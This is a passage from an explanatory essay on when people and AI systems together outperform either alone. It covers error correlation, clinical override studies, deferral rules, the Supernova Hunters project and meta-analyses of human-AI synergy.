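Cebrian was "fully confident" that his team could have solved the challenge in a week without the sabotage. The team solved three puzzles in four days, which is good evidence for that, but the work was already getting harder. The third puzzle needed about 2.5 times as many correct joins as the first and took ten times as many hours of labor. Progress on the fourth was slower than on the third even before the attacks, and the fifth was far larger than anything the volunteers had finished. Before the contest, Cebrian had thought the challenge might take as many as 100,000 people, along with computer vision. He got about 3,500 people and, apparently, no working computer vision. Sabotage explains why the team stalled when it did, but it might well have stalled later anyway because it lacked software that could narrow down the matches.

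Accounts differ on how far the team got. UC San Diego reported that the team completed four puzzles and found one of the three clues in the fifth, while Stefanovitch and colleagues write that the fourth was only about 10 percent complete. Both could be right if the volunteers found enough of the fourth document to answer DARPA's questions, since the rules did not require a full reconstruction.

This evidence comes from one contest, in which each team competed once and only one is known to have been attacked. The two teams' final places can't isolate the effect of openness, because the teams also differed in software, size and starting date, and only the winners are known to have used the yellow dots. DARPA's test was also narrow, because teams worked on the pieces of one document at a time, whereas a real bin of shredded paper would mix many documents together. The measurements of recovery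 are especially limited, because the crowd fully repaired only one attack without the organizers' help, and that attack lasted just over two minutes.

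## When can two imperfect judges be combined into a better one?

The San Diego volunteers could correct one another's ordinary mistakes because they rarely made the same mistake at the same time. Shared mistakes matter just as much in the simplest hybrid, where one person and one program answer the same question and a person or a rule combines their answers.

Suppose a person and a machine each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The person gets 800 right and the machine gets 850. Whether the pair can beat the machine also depends on how often both are wrong on the same question. If their errors are independent, the machine is wrong on 15 percent of the 200 questions the person got wrong, or 30 questions. If the same questions are hard for both, they share more errors. The table compares independent errors with a case in which both are wrong on 100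 questions.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 750 |
| Only the machine right | 170 | 100 |
| Only the person right | 120 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 290 | 150 |
| Share of disagreements the pair must settle correctly to beat the machine | more than 58.6% | more than 66.7% |
| Best possible score from choosing between the answers | 97% | 90% |

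If the pair keeps every answer on which the two agree, only the disagreements are left to decide. With independent errors, agreement supplies 680 correct answers, so the pair needs more than 170 of the 290 disagreements to pass the machine's 850. Always following the machine gets exactly 170 of them, and tossing a coin gets about 145, which would leave the pair at 825. The required share depends on two quantities:

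required share = 1/2 + (difference in accuracy) / (2 × share of cases in dispute)

Two equally accurate judges do better together if they settle their disagreements better than a coin toss would. If one judge is more accurate, the pair must settle disagreements well enough to make up the gap before it can beat that judge. This is harder when the judges make the same errors, because they disagree less often.

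### Measuring shared errors

Error correlation puts the overlap on one scale. Mark each question 1 if the person is wrong and 0 if not, do the same for the machine, and take the correlation between the two lists. If e_H and e_M are the two error rates, it works out as

error correlation = (share both get wrong − e_H × e_M) / √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M))

The correlation between the person's errors and the machine's is 0 when the errors are independent and about 0.49 when both are wrong on 100 questions. With these accuracies it can't exceed 0.84. At that value, the person makes every error the machine makes and so can't correct any of them.

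People's errors often overlap less with a machine's than machines' errors do with one another. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real evidence photographs, such as pictures of damaged goods, from AI-generated ones. People's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models' errors, while the four models' errors were strongly correlated, so a second model would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. But having different errors does not guarantee that people will be useful partners. They were right only 64.8 percent of the time, and they did about as well as chance on pictures from the two best image generators.

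The last row of the table is a ceiling, because choosing between two answers can't help when both are wrong. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes this ceiling as the benchmark for complementarity, at least where the stakes are high. A pair that only ever picks one of the two given answers can never beat that benchmark. This seems too strict as a definition of success, since a pair that scored 95 percent in the example would fail. But it is a useful reminder that scoring above the ceiling requires an answer that neither judge gave.

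The ceiling can also be far above what the judges achieve, alone or combined. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which involves no people, reports that at least one of 15 language models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the best single model scored 90.5 percent and a majority vote 84.3 percent. When models failed on a question, 87 percent of them on average chose the same wrong option. The 98.4 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 programs guessing at random would be right about 98.7 percent of the time.

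### Overrides in seven clinical studies

What matters, then, is how the disagreements turn out. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition. Suppose the final answer never departs from one on which the person and the machine agree. Then the pair shows synergy exactly when both of these hold:

- When the final answer follows the person against the machine, it is right more often than wrong.
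- When the final answer follows the machine against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

The final answers differ from the machine's only where the person overrides it, so the pair beats the machine alone only if those overrides fix more errors than they introduce. Likewise, the pair beats the person alone only if switching to the machine's answers fixes more errors than it introduces.

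Suppose that in the independent version of the example, the pair follows the person in 100 of the 290 disagreements, and the person is right in 70 of those 100. Compared with the machine alone, the pair gains 70 correct answers and loses 30, so it gets 890 right. If the person were right in only 45, the pair would get 840 right, fewer than the machine's 850.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. Five used a simulated AI, and the other two, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used real systems.

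| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Clinicians overrode the AI (right / wrong) | AI's answer prevailed (right / wrong) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | No |
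| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | Yes |

The AI's answers passed the test in all seven studies, because clinicians who switched to them were right more often than wrong. The three successes differed from the four failures in how often clinicians were right when they overrode the AI. In the knee study, radiologists kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were wrong 238 times. In the colorectal study, endoscopists did so 1,205 times and were wrong only 251 times.

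Low error correlation doesn't explain the difference between these two studies. The counts imply an error correlation of about 0.04 for the knee study, where the combination failed, and 0.36 for the colorectal study, where it succeeded. The radiologists had plenty of disagreements that could have improved their accuracy, but they settled too many of them wrongly. Low correlation makes a gain possible, but achieving it requires knowing which answer to trust.

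In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all three successes it was slightly less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting it. Their counts don't fit that explanation very well, because in the four failures the clinicians kept their own answer in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements, and the AI was right in most of those cases. They did worse than the AI mainly because they ignored good advice, not because they accepted bad advice (automation bias). A simpler reading is that people have to be more selective about overriding a better AI, and these clinicians were not selective enough.

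Real clinicians do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a second condition, under which the net gain from overrides in each direction must exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers. In the X-ray study, orthopedists abandoned 16 correct shared answers and fixed 10 wrong ones, but their overrides gained far more than the net loss of six. In the colitis study, abandoning shared answers helped, accounting for 37 of the 70 correct answers that clinicians gained over their first attempts. Some of that gain might have occurred without any AI, since every clinician got a second look at each case, and the counts can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the second look.

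Like any measure of synergy, these counts are available only afterwards, but an organization can use them to decide which records to keep. A hospital that logged the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the eventual diagnosis could find out whether overrides were helping.

### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

A formula for merging the two answers can't replace this record-keeping if it uses only the overall accuracies, 80 percent for the person and 85 percent for the machine. It can't distinguish one disagreement from another. The machine is more likely to be right in each, so the formula should follow the machine every time, which gives the same answers as the machine alone. Any gain has to come from information that varies from case to case.

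Having judges give probabilities instead of a bare yes or no does not guarantee that combining them will help, even if the probabilities are calibrated, so that of all the cases a judge rates at 70 percent, 70 percent turn out to be yes. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning the judges' probabilities into a yes or no will do worse than the *less* accurate judge in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

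Their proof constructs such situations, and a small one with invented numbers shows how they work. Two judges, A and B, assess 24 cases:

| Number of cases | True answer | A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | No | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 7 | Yes | 100% | 70% |
| 7 | Yes | 70% | 100% |

Both judges are calibrated. For instance, A gives 70 percent to ten cases, and seven of them are yes. If each judge answers yes above 50 percent and no below it, each gets 19 of the 24 cases right. Following whichever judge is more confident gets only 18 right. In the first two rows, the judge at 70 percent is more confident than the judge at 40 percent, so the rule gives yes for all six cases, but the correct answer for all six is no. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55 percent in those rows and also gets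 18 right.

Each judge's 70 percent is accurate on average, but not when the other judge says 40. Someone who had kept a record of both judges together would notice that the correct answer is always no for this combination, and could get all 24 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful methods rely either on independence between the judges or on data about how their answers jointly relate to the truth. They note that a typical hybrid, in which a person sees a program's probability and then decides, guarantees neither.

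The theorem rules out a guarantee across all possible situations, but simple rules can still work well in many real ones. The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by the number correct. If the goal is an accurate probability, scored by squared error, averaging the two judges' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate judge.

The one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain. One party can then make the decisions by default while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The models that Tan and colleagues tested come close to this certainty when they call a photograph fake. They missed most of the fakes from the better generators but called none of the 200 authentic photographs fake. If the models behaved the same way on new photographs, a reviewer could accept a model's verdict of "fake" and otherwise use human judgment.

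### How much confidence can add

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested a combination rule that learns from past cases. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of severity, producing 4,800 images, and 145 people sorted these into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and five image-recognition programs gave a probability for every category. The researchers used images with known answers to train a statistical model to combine one person's judgments with one program's, then tested it on other images.

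On the most distorted images, the combined answers were 63.6 percent correct when the model used neither side's confidence. Adding the person's ratings raised this to 68.6 percent, adding the program's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7 percent, and using both raised it to 72.2 percent. Also accounting for the mistakes each side typically made in each category raised accuracy to 74.8 percent. On the least distorted images, the full model improved accuracy less, from 89.5 to 93.3 percent. The program's confidence helped more than the person's, probably in part because it covered all 16 categories while people rated only the one they chose.

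Steyvers and colleagues also derived how much an ideal combination can gain. Imagine that each judge gets a noisy reading of the evidence, and answers yes if the reading is above a dividing line. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. A judge's sensitivity, d, is how far the average reading for a yes case lies above the line, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Now average the readings of two equally sensitive judges whose noise has correlation r. The average signal stays the same, but some of the noise cancels, and its variance falls to (1 + r)/2 of what it was. So

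pooled sensitivity = d × √(2 / (1 + r))

If the two judges' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), combining them raises sensitivity by a factor of 1.41. Two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time on an even mix of yes and no cases would then be right 88.3 percent of the time together. At r = 0.4, roughly what Steyvers and colleagues estimated between people and programs, the pair reaches 84.3 percent. At r = 0.7, their estimate for two people, it reaches 81.9 percent. The lower correlation between people and programs explains why adding a somewhat less accurate program can help a person more than adding a second person. In the experiment, though, a weak program was sometimes the worse partner. Their paper uses "complementarity" to mean that the mixed pair beats both two people and two programs, which is a different test from synergy.

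When the judges are unequal, the formula becomes

pooled sensitivity² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2r × d_H × d_M) / (1 − r²)

In the worked example, the person's sensitivity is about 0.84 and the machine's is about 1.04. If their evidence fits this model and r is 0, ideal pooling gets 90.9 percent of cases right, compared with 85 percent for the machine alone and a ceiling of 97 percent. If both are wrong on 100 cases, which corresponds to r of about 0.75, the ceiling is 90 percent, but ideal pooling gets only about 85.1 percent right, barely better than the machine alone.

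### Is there a correlation above which no gain is possible?

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that once the correlation between two judges' errors passes a critical value, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better judge. They say this value is roughly equal to the judges' accuracy when both are equally accurate. For example, they say two radiologists who are each right 75 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.8, probably can't improve by pooling their answers.

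This conflicts with the formula above, in which two equal judges gain at any correlation below 1. Guo and colleagues also assume Gaussian evidence, so their example can be checked against the formula. For these radiologists, an error correlation of 0.8 corresponds to r of about 0.96, and pooling raises their accuracy from 75 to about 75.2 percent, a real gain but too small to justify paying a second radiologist. Their proof sketch leads to the same result. Two equal judges gain from pooling if the best rule settles more than half of their disagreements correctly, and in the sketch that share falls to one half only as the correlation approaches 1. The claimed threshold therefore appears to be mistaken, at least for equal judges.

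When the judges are unequal, the weaker one adds nothing if r equals the ratio of its sensitivity to the stronger one's, which is 0.81 in the worked example. Above that value, the formula gives a gain again, because the stronger judge can use the weaker one's reading to cancel some of the shared noise. This requires knowing r and both sensitivities rather precisely, so it has little practical use.

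In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who makes numerical forecasts and can also see an AI's. If the person knows exactly how both sets of forecasts relate to the truth, any AI forecast that adds information can help. But people often don't know how good the AI is on their particular task, for instance because the model is new. Byun and Wilder find a threshold for when such a person can be sure of benefiting, whatever the AI's quality turns out to be within some plausible range.

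The answer depends on how the errors are related. If the AI has at least some positive relation to the truth, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, a cautious adjustment toward the AI always helps. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of a gain only when

largest plausible shared error < weakest plausible link between AI and truth × share of the person's forecast that is noise

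The shared error and the AI's link to the truth are both covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. If half of the variance in the person's forecasts is noise, the link has to be more than twice as large as the shared error. The condition is stricter for skilled people, because less of the variance in their forecasts is noise. Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to look for factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

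### Deferral

Pooling usually requires people to look at every case, which takes a lot of their time. Deferral avoids this with a rule that sends each case to either the machine or a person, and only that one decides. Suppose the machine in the worked example gets 595 of 600 easy questions right but only 255 of the other 400, while the person gets 490 of the easy questions and 310 of the others right. The machine is still better overall, by 850 to 800. If the machine answers the easy questions and the person answers the other 400, together they get 595 + 310 = 905 right, and the person doesn't have to look at the 600 easy ones. Triage of mammograms works in much the same way.

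In its basic form, the rule defers to the person when their expected error on a case, plus a penalty for asking them, is lower than the machine's. Deferral can therefore beat the better judge only if the weaker judge is better on some identifiable group of cases. If the machine is better on every group, the rule should never defer, except perhaps to meet a legal requirement.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how accuracy can suffer when only one party decides. A patient belongs to one of four classes, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The machine has one fact, perhaps from the vital signs, and the doctor learns the other by talking to the patient. Each can narrow the four classes to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. Any rule that uses the machine's fact to decide who answers will also be right half the time. A program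 that received both facts would always be right.

One proposal is for the machine to ask the expert for information, such as an observation or a test result, and combine it with its own. Under a limited budget, it should ask about the cases where the answer is expected to improve its prediction the most. Deferral is the special case in which the expert supplies a final answer and the machine adopts it.

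A better prediction helps a decision only if it changes what people do. Suppose software gives a patient a 60 percent chance of having an illness, and a radiologist's reading lowers this to 40 percent. If doctors treat whenever the chance exceeds one half, the reading changes the decision. If missing the illness is so serious that they treat above one in six, it doesn't. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 pairings of reader and task. With the threshold at one half, the readings that improved the software's prediction most also tended to be the most useful for the decision in all 25 pairings. With the threshold at five in six, which suits a risky treatment, the estimates showed no reading that would have changed the decision in 18 of the 25. A deferral rule that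 sends people the cases where they would improve the prediction most may therefore waste their time.

The rules also need data that organizations may not have. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes, among other things, that past cases include both the right answer and the expert's recorded answer, and that conditions stay the same after the system goes into use. The rule goes out of date if the expert improves, gets tired or leaves, and presumably also if the machine is updated.

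### Supernova Hunters

Astronomers tested pooling on a live search for exploding stars. Supernova Hunters, the successor to the volunteer project that a program had replaced in 2012, opened in July 2016 with images from the Pan-STARRS1 telescope in Hawaii. Wright, Lintott and colleagues (2017), in *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications*, describe how it worked:

1. A neural network, a program that learns from labeled examples, gave each candidate a score between 0 and 1. Candidates below 0.436 normally went no further.
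2. At least seven volunteers looked at each remaining candidate and said whether it was real. The share who said yes became the human score.
3. The combined score was the plain average, (human score + network score) / 2, and any candidate above a chosen cut-off counted as real.

They developed the rule on 3,384 candidates and tested it on 10,908 new ones, using the astronomers' own judgments as the right answers. The table shows the share of real objects each method missed when the cut-off let through a given share of false candidates.

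| False candidates let through | Volunteers missed | Network missed | Average of the two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 58.7% |
| 5% | 56.3% | 69.7% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% |

The average beat both parties at every level, so about the simplest rule possible produced synergy. Peng and colleagues showed that this kind of fixed rule comes with no guarantee, but it worked here because the two scores were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.24 in the first set and 0.12 in the second. It is fairly clear why the scores differed. The network had learned mostly from faint objects and often got bright ones wrong, while volunteers were good at bright objects and struggled with faint ones. Giving more weight to volunteers with a good record reduced the combined misses further, to 30.2 percent at the 5 percent level.

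The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. Nearly all the candidates had already passed its cut-off, so the easiest cases had been removed before the test began. That probably made the network look worse than it would on all the telescope's detections, and may also have lowered the correlation. The human score came from a small crowd, and a single volunteer would presumably have done worse.

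For one week, Wright and colleagues lowered the network's cut-off to 0.3 to see what it had been rejecting. One of the extra candidates scored 0.39, and every volunteer who saw it said it was real. It was a supernova, now listed as SN 2016fev, and the usual cut-off would have discarded it before anyone looked at it.

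## How often do people with AI beat the better of the two?

In Supernova Hunters, volunteers and a neural network did better together than either did alone, and three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed also showed synergy. Cases like these can't show how common synergy is, partly because people are more likely to write about a hybrid that worked. A meta-analysis gives a better idea. Researchers gather every experiment that meets criteria they set in advance, convert the results to a common scale and average them.

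Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, but only 74 met their criteria, which included reporting scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Those papers describe 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of a system or used several measures, so they produced 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

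The common scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. If people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 75, g is about 0.5. Overall, the hybrids scored 0.64 above the human alone and 0.23 below the better of human or AI alone. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.64 means that the average person with AI outscored about 74 percent of people without it. So AI helped people considerably, but on average the stronger party did better alone.

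### Why both averages can be true

The two averages use different baselines, and the gap between them comes from the experiments in which the AI was the stronger party:

| Who did better alone | Hybrid compared with the human | Hybrid compared with the better party |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.46 | 0.46 (the same comparison) |
| AI | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| All experiments | 0.64 | −0.23 |

When the AI was stronger, using it helped people a lot but closed only a little over half the gap between them and the AI. When the human was stronger, the human and AI together usually did better than either alone.

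If people were stronger in about 30 percent of the comparisons and the AI in 70 percent, the averages would be 0.66 and −0.24, close to the reported ones. This calculation is rough, because the statistical model weights each result by its precision, but it suggests that the AI was stronger in most of the comparisons. The reported −0.23 therefore depends partly on which tasks and programs researchers chose. If people had been stronger in 60 percent of the comparisons, the same calculation would give an average slightly above zero.

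The bird photographs and fake hotel reviews illustrate the two rows. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. People alone were better than the AI at classifying the birds and worse at spotting the fake reviews, and people with AI beat the better of the two only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

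Another possible, simpler reason is that people made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems, so the result tends to start from the person's answer and change only when the AI persuades them. A person who is stronger than the AI starts at the level the hybrid has to beat and needs only a few good corrections, while a weaker person starts well below it and has to accept the AI's answer most of the time just to catch up.

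### Decisions, creation and explanations

Results also varied by type of task. In decision tasks, which made up about 85 percent of the effect sizes, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and the hybrids scored 0.27 below the better party. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 above it. However, the creation figure rests on only 34 effect sizes and is not significantly above zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). The evidence that hybrids did better in creation tasks than in decision tasks is stronger than the evidence that they beat the better party in creation tasks.

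Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine does well. An artistic image, for instance, needs an idea and then routine work to fill in the details. That is plausible, but the AI systems in these experiments may also have been weaker at creating things than at choosing between options, and synergy was more common when the AI was weaker. The meta-analysis looked at one factor at a time, so it can't separate the two explanations.

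Much of the research in those years tried to improve hybrids by showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence. Neither made a detectable difference on average, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, gives a reason not to drop explanations yet. Experiments with explanations tended to show synergy if participants also learned whether their answers had been right, and losses if they didn't, so an average near zero could hide two opposite effects. But most of the experiments gave no such feedback, and the reanalysis describes the overall advantage of feedback as tentative.

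### How far to trust the 2024 averages

Some of the experiments differ so much that their average is a poor guide to any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7 percent of the variation in the synergy results comes from something other than sampling error, such as differences in tasks, people and software. The type of task and the relative strength of the person and the software explain some of this variation, but much remains unexplained.

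The overall result is fairly robust to removing any one paper, with the average staying between −0.28 and −0.19. Publication bias also seems unlikely to have produced it, since journals would presumably prefer to publish successes. The 0.64 gain over the human alone is less certain because less precise studies tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

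Comparing a hybrid with the better of two scores also puts the hybrid at a slight disadvantage. When the human and the AI are about equally good, luck partly decides which scores higher, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. This could explain a small shortfall, but hardly one of 0.54.

A more important limitation is that the experiments covered a narrow range of hybrids. In almost all of them, the AI gave advice and a person decided. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect size was 0.22 above the better party, but this rests on only four effect sizes, and the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that AI advice often doesn't produce synergy, but very weak evidence about dividing the work.

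The systems studied are also old, because the search ended three months after the release of GPT-4 and so included little work on large language models.

### The 2026 update

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. As of October 26, 2026, the new analysis covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier one. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone. On average, then, switching to generative AI did not produce synergy. The confidence intervals for both figures overlap with those from 2024, so the evidence doesn't show that hybrids have become worse.

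The two figures rest on very different amounts of evidence. This time a paper did not need to report how the AI did alone, and only 54 of the 451 experiments did. They supplied 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, or about 9 percent. The rest can't be used to tell whether adding people improved on the AI alone. Experiments with an AI-alone condition may also differ from the others, for example because that condition is easier to add when a task has a clear right answer. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

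Gains over the human were again larger when the AI was better than the human. Hybrids in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better than other hybrids by both measures. Unlike in 2024, gains over the human were larger when the AI gave explanations. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as hypotheses for new experiments.

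AI agents did almost all the work of this meta-analysis, which the researchers plan to update as new papers appear. Starting from 15,495 records, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 models read the titles and abstracts, then the full papers, and extracted the numbers. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage. These checks are reassuring about the extracted numbers, but the samples were small, and two models can misread the same experiment in the same way.

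*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers. Publication can take a year or two, so many of the experiments must have used models much weaker than the ones that reviewed the papers.

### Experiments that tested all three

Several recent medical studies compare clinicians, AI and the two together. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians who worked with language models. In the studies that tested all three arrangements, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone, but Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

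Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalyzed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. They split the data into six settings, with 8,723 judgments in all. Clinicians and software both gave probabilities, and each answer scored 1 minus its squared error. A clinician who put the chance of disease at 80 percent for a patient who had it would score 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

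In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The gains over unaided clinicians ranged from 0.002 to 0.084, and two were too small to distinguish from zero. The losses against the AI ranged from 0.014 to 0.033. In the melanoma study, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not help, and the gap to the AI was somewhat larger with them. The six settings are variations on two studies, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

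Khosravi and Huo contrast this with CentaurEval, a 2026 coding benchmark designed for collaboration. An AI agent alone solved 0.67 percent of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89 percent, and people working with the agent solved 31.11 percent. The synergy of about 12 percentage points fits the earlier pattern, because the human was the stronger party. But an agent that fails almost everything is unusual, so the result probably applies more to tasks chosen because they require collaboration than to programming in general. It also shows that an agent that can finish almost nothing alone can still help people solve far more tasks.

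### Large experiments at work

Most of the best-known experiments on generative AI at work ask a different question, as their designs show:

| Experiment | Was there a group without AI? | Did anyone score the AI alone? | What the experiment can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, 758 consultants | Yes | No | Augmentation |
| Laboratory study, 122 teams | Yes | No | Augmentation |
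| Procter & Gamble, 776 professionals | Yes | No | Augmentation |
| Gap Inc., 388 employees | No | No | Neither |

*Harnessing Abundance* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment with consultants. On 18 creative and analytical subtasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that scored over 40 percent higher in quality than those without it. On another task, which GPT-4 could not do reliably, access to it made their work worse. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) describes a laboratory study in which 435 people worked in teams with no AI, one shared ChatGPT account or one account per member.

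The experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, came closest to ordinary work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) had professionals at the company spend a day between May and July 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. There were 776 participants in the working paper and 791 in the 2026 journal version, which includes 15 people who did not complete the surveys.

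The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who did not know the conditions rated each proposal from 1 to 10. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher.

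The evidence that AI helped is strong for individuals but weaker for pairs. Pairs with AI scored only about 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce outstanding proposals. About 15 percent of their proposals ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8 percent for people working alone without AI, but the advantage over pairs without AI was again not statistically significant. The journal version attributes a "unique synergy" to adding AI to human teams, but the phrase does not refer to outperforming both the people and the AI.

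The lack of an AI-alone condition matters a good deal because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. Their choices and edits may have improved the text, or GPT-4 might have scored just as well with the same problem description and no human editing. Testing this would have taken little extra work, since the judges were already rating hundreds of proposals.

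One result suggests that people contributed their own judgment about which idea was best, and that AI may have weakened it. Everyone wrote five initial ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for participants with AI. Participants with AI still did better overall because their ideas were better on average.

### Comparing one hybrid with another

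Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested how people should use AI once they have it. At the clothing retailer Gap Inc., 194 pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells it. Half of the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to follow a protocol:

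1. Meet by video call.
2. Talk through the plan while the software transcribes the conversation.
3. Ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

The pairs with the protocol did much worse, averaging 10.68 points out of 22, compared with 15.63 for the others. Only 71 of the 97 pairs with the protocol handed in a document, compared with 93 of the 97 other pairs.

Problems with the design make the size of this effect uncertain. All the pairs with the protocol worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. Farach and colleagues estimate that time of day could explain the whole gap only if its effect were about three times the largest found in earlier research. A language model graded the documents and tended to favor longer ones. Adjusting for length cuts the gap from about 5 points to 3.3, and the direction of the result held when people graded a sample of the documents.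 Many pairs with the protocol never connected to a call. The 22 pairs that reported following the protocol as intended and handed in a document still averaged 12.5, but they may differ from the rest in other ways. The protocol probably did harm in that setting, though some of the harm came from failed calls rather than the idea itself.

The same employees then wrote individual responses to concerns about AI. Half had been trained to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and half had received ordinary software training. The average scores, 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, did not differ significantly, in part because 68 percent of the documents got full marks.

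This experiment compared one hybrid with another, so even a perfect version of it could not show augmentation or synergy. The comparison is useful to a company that has already decided to use Copilot, but it can't show whether employees using Copilot do better than they would without it, or better than Copilot would alone.

Running the AI alone is not enough for a comparison either if nobody scores the results. In a smaller study, *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four researchers had 100 minutes to produce a research paper with AI tools. An automated system worked on the same problem without human help and finished a complete draft. Nobody scored its paper or the teams' papers, so the study doesn't show whether the system's draft was any good.

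### Estimating the missing comparison

Organizations that already use a hybrid have the same gap in their records. They know how each task turned out with both parties involved, but not how the person or the AI would have done alone. Redoing everything twice would be very expensive, so Khosravi and Huo propose redoing a random sample:

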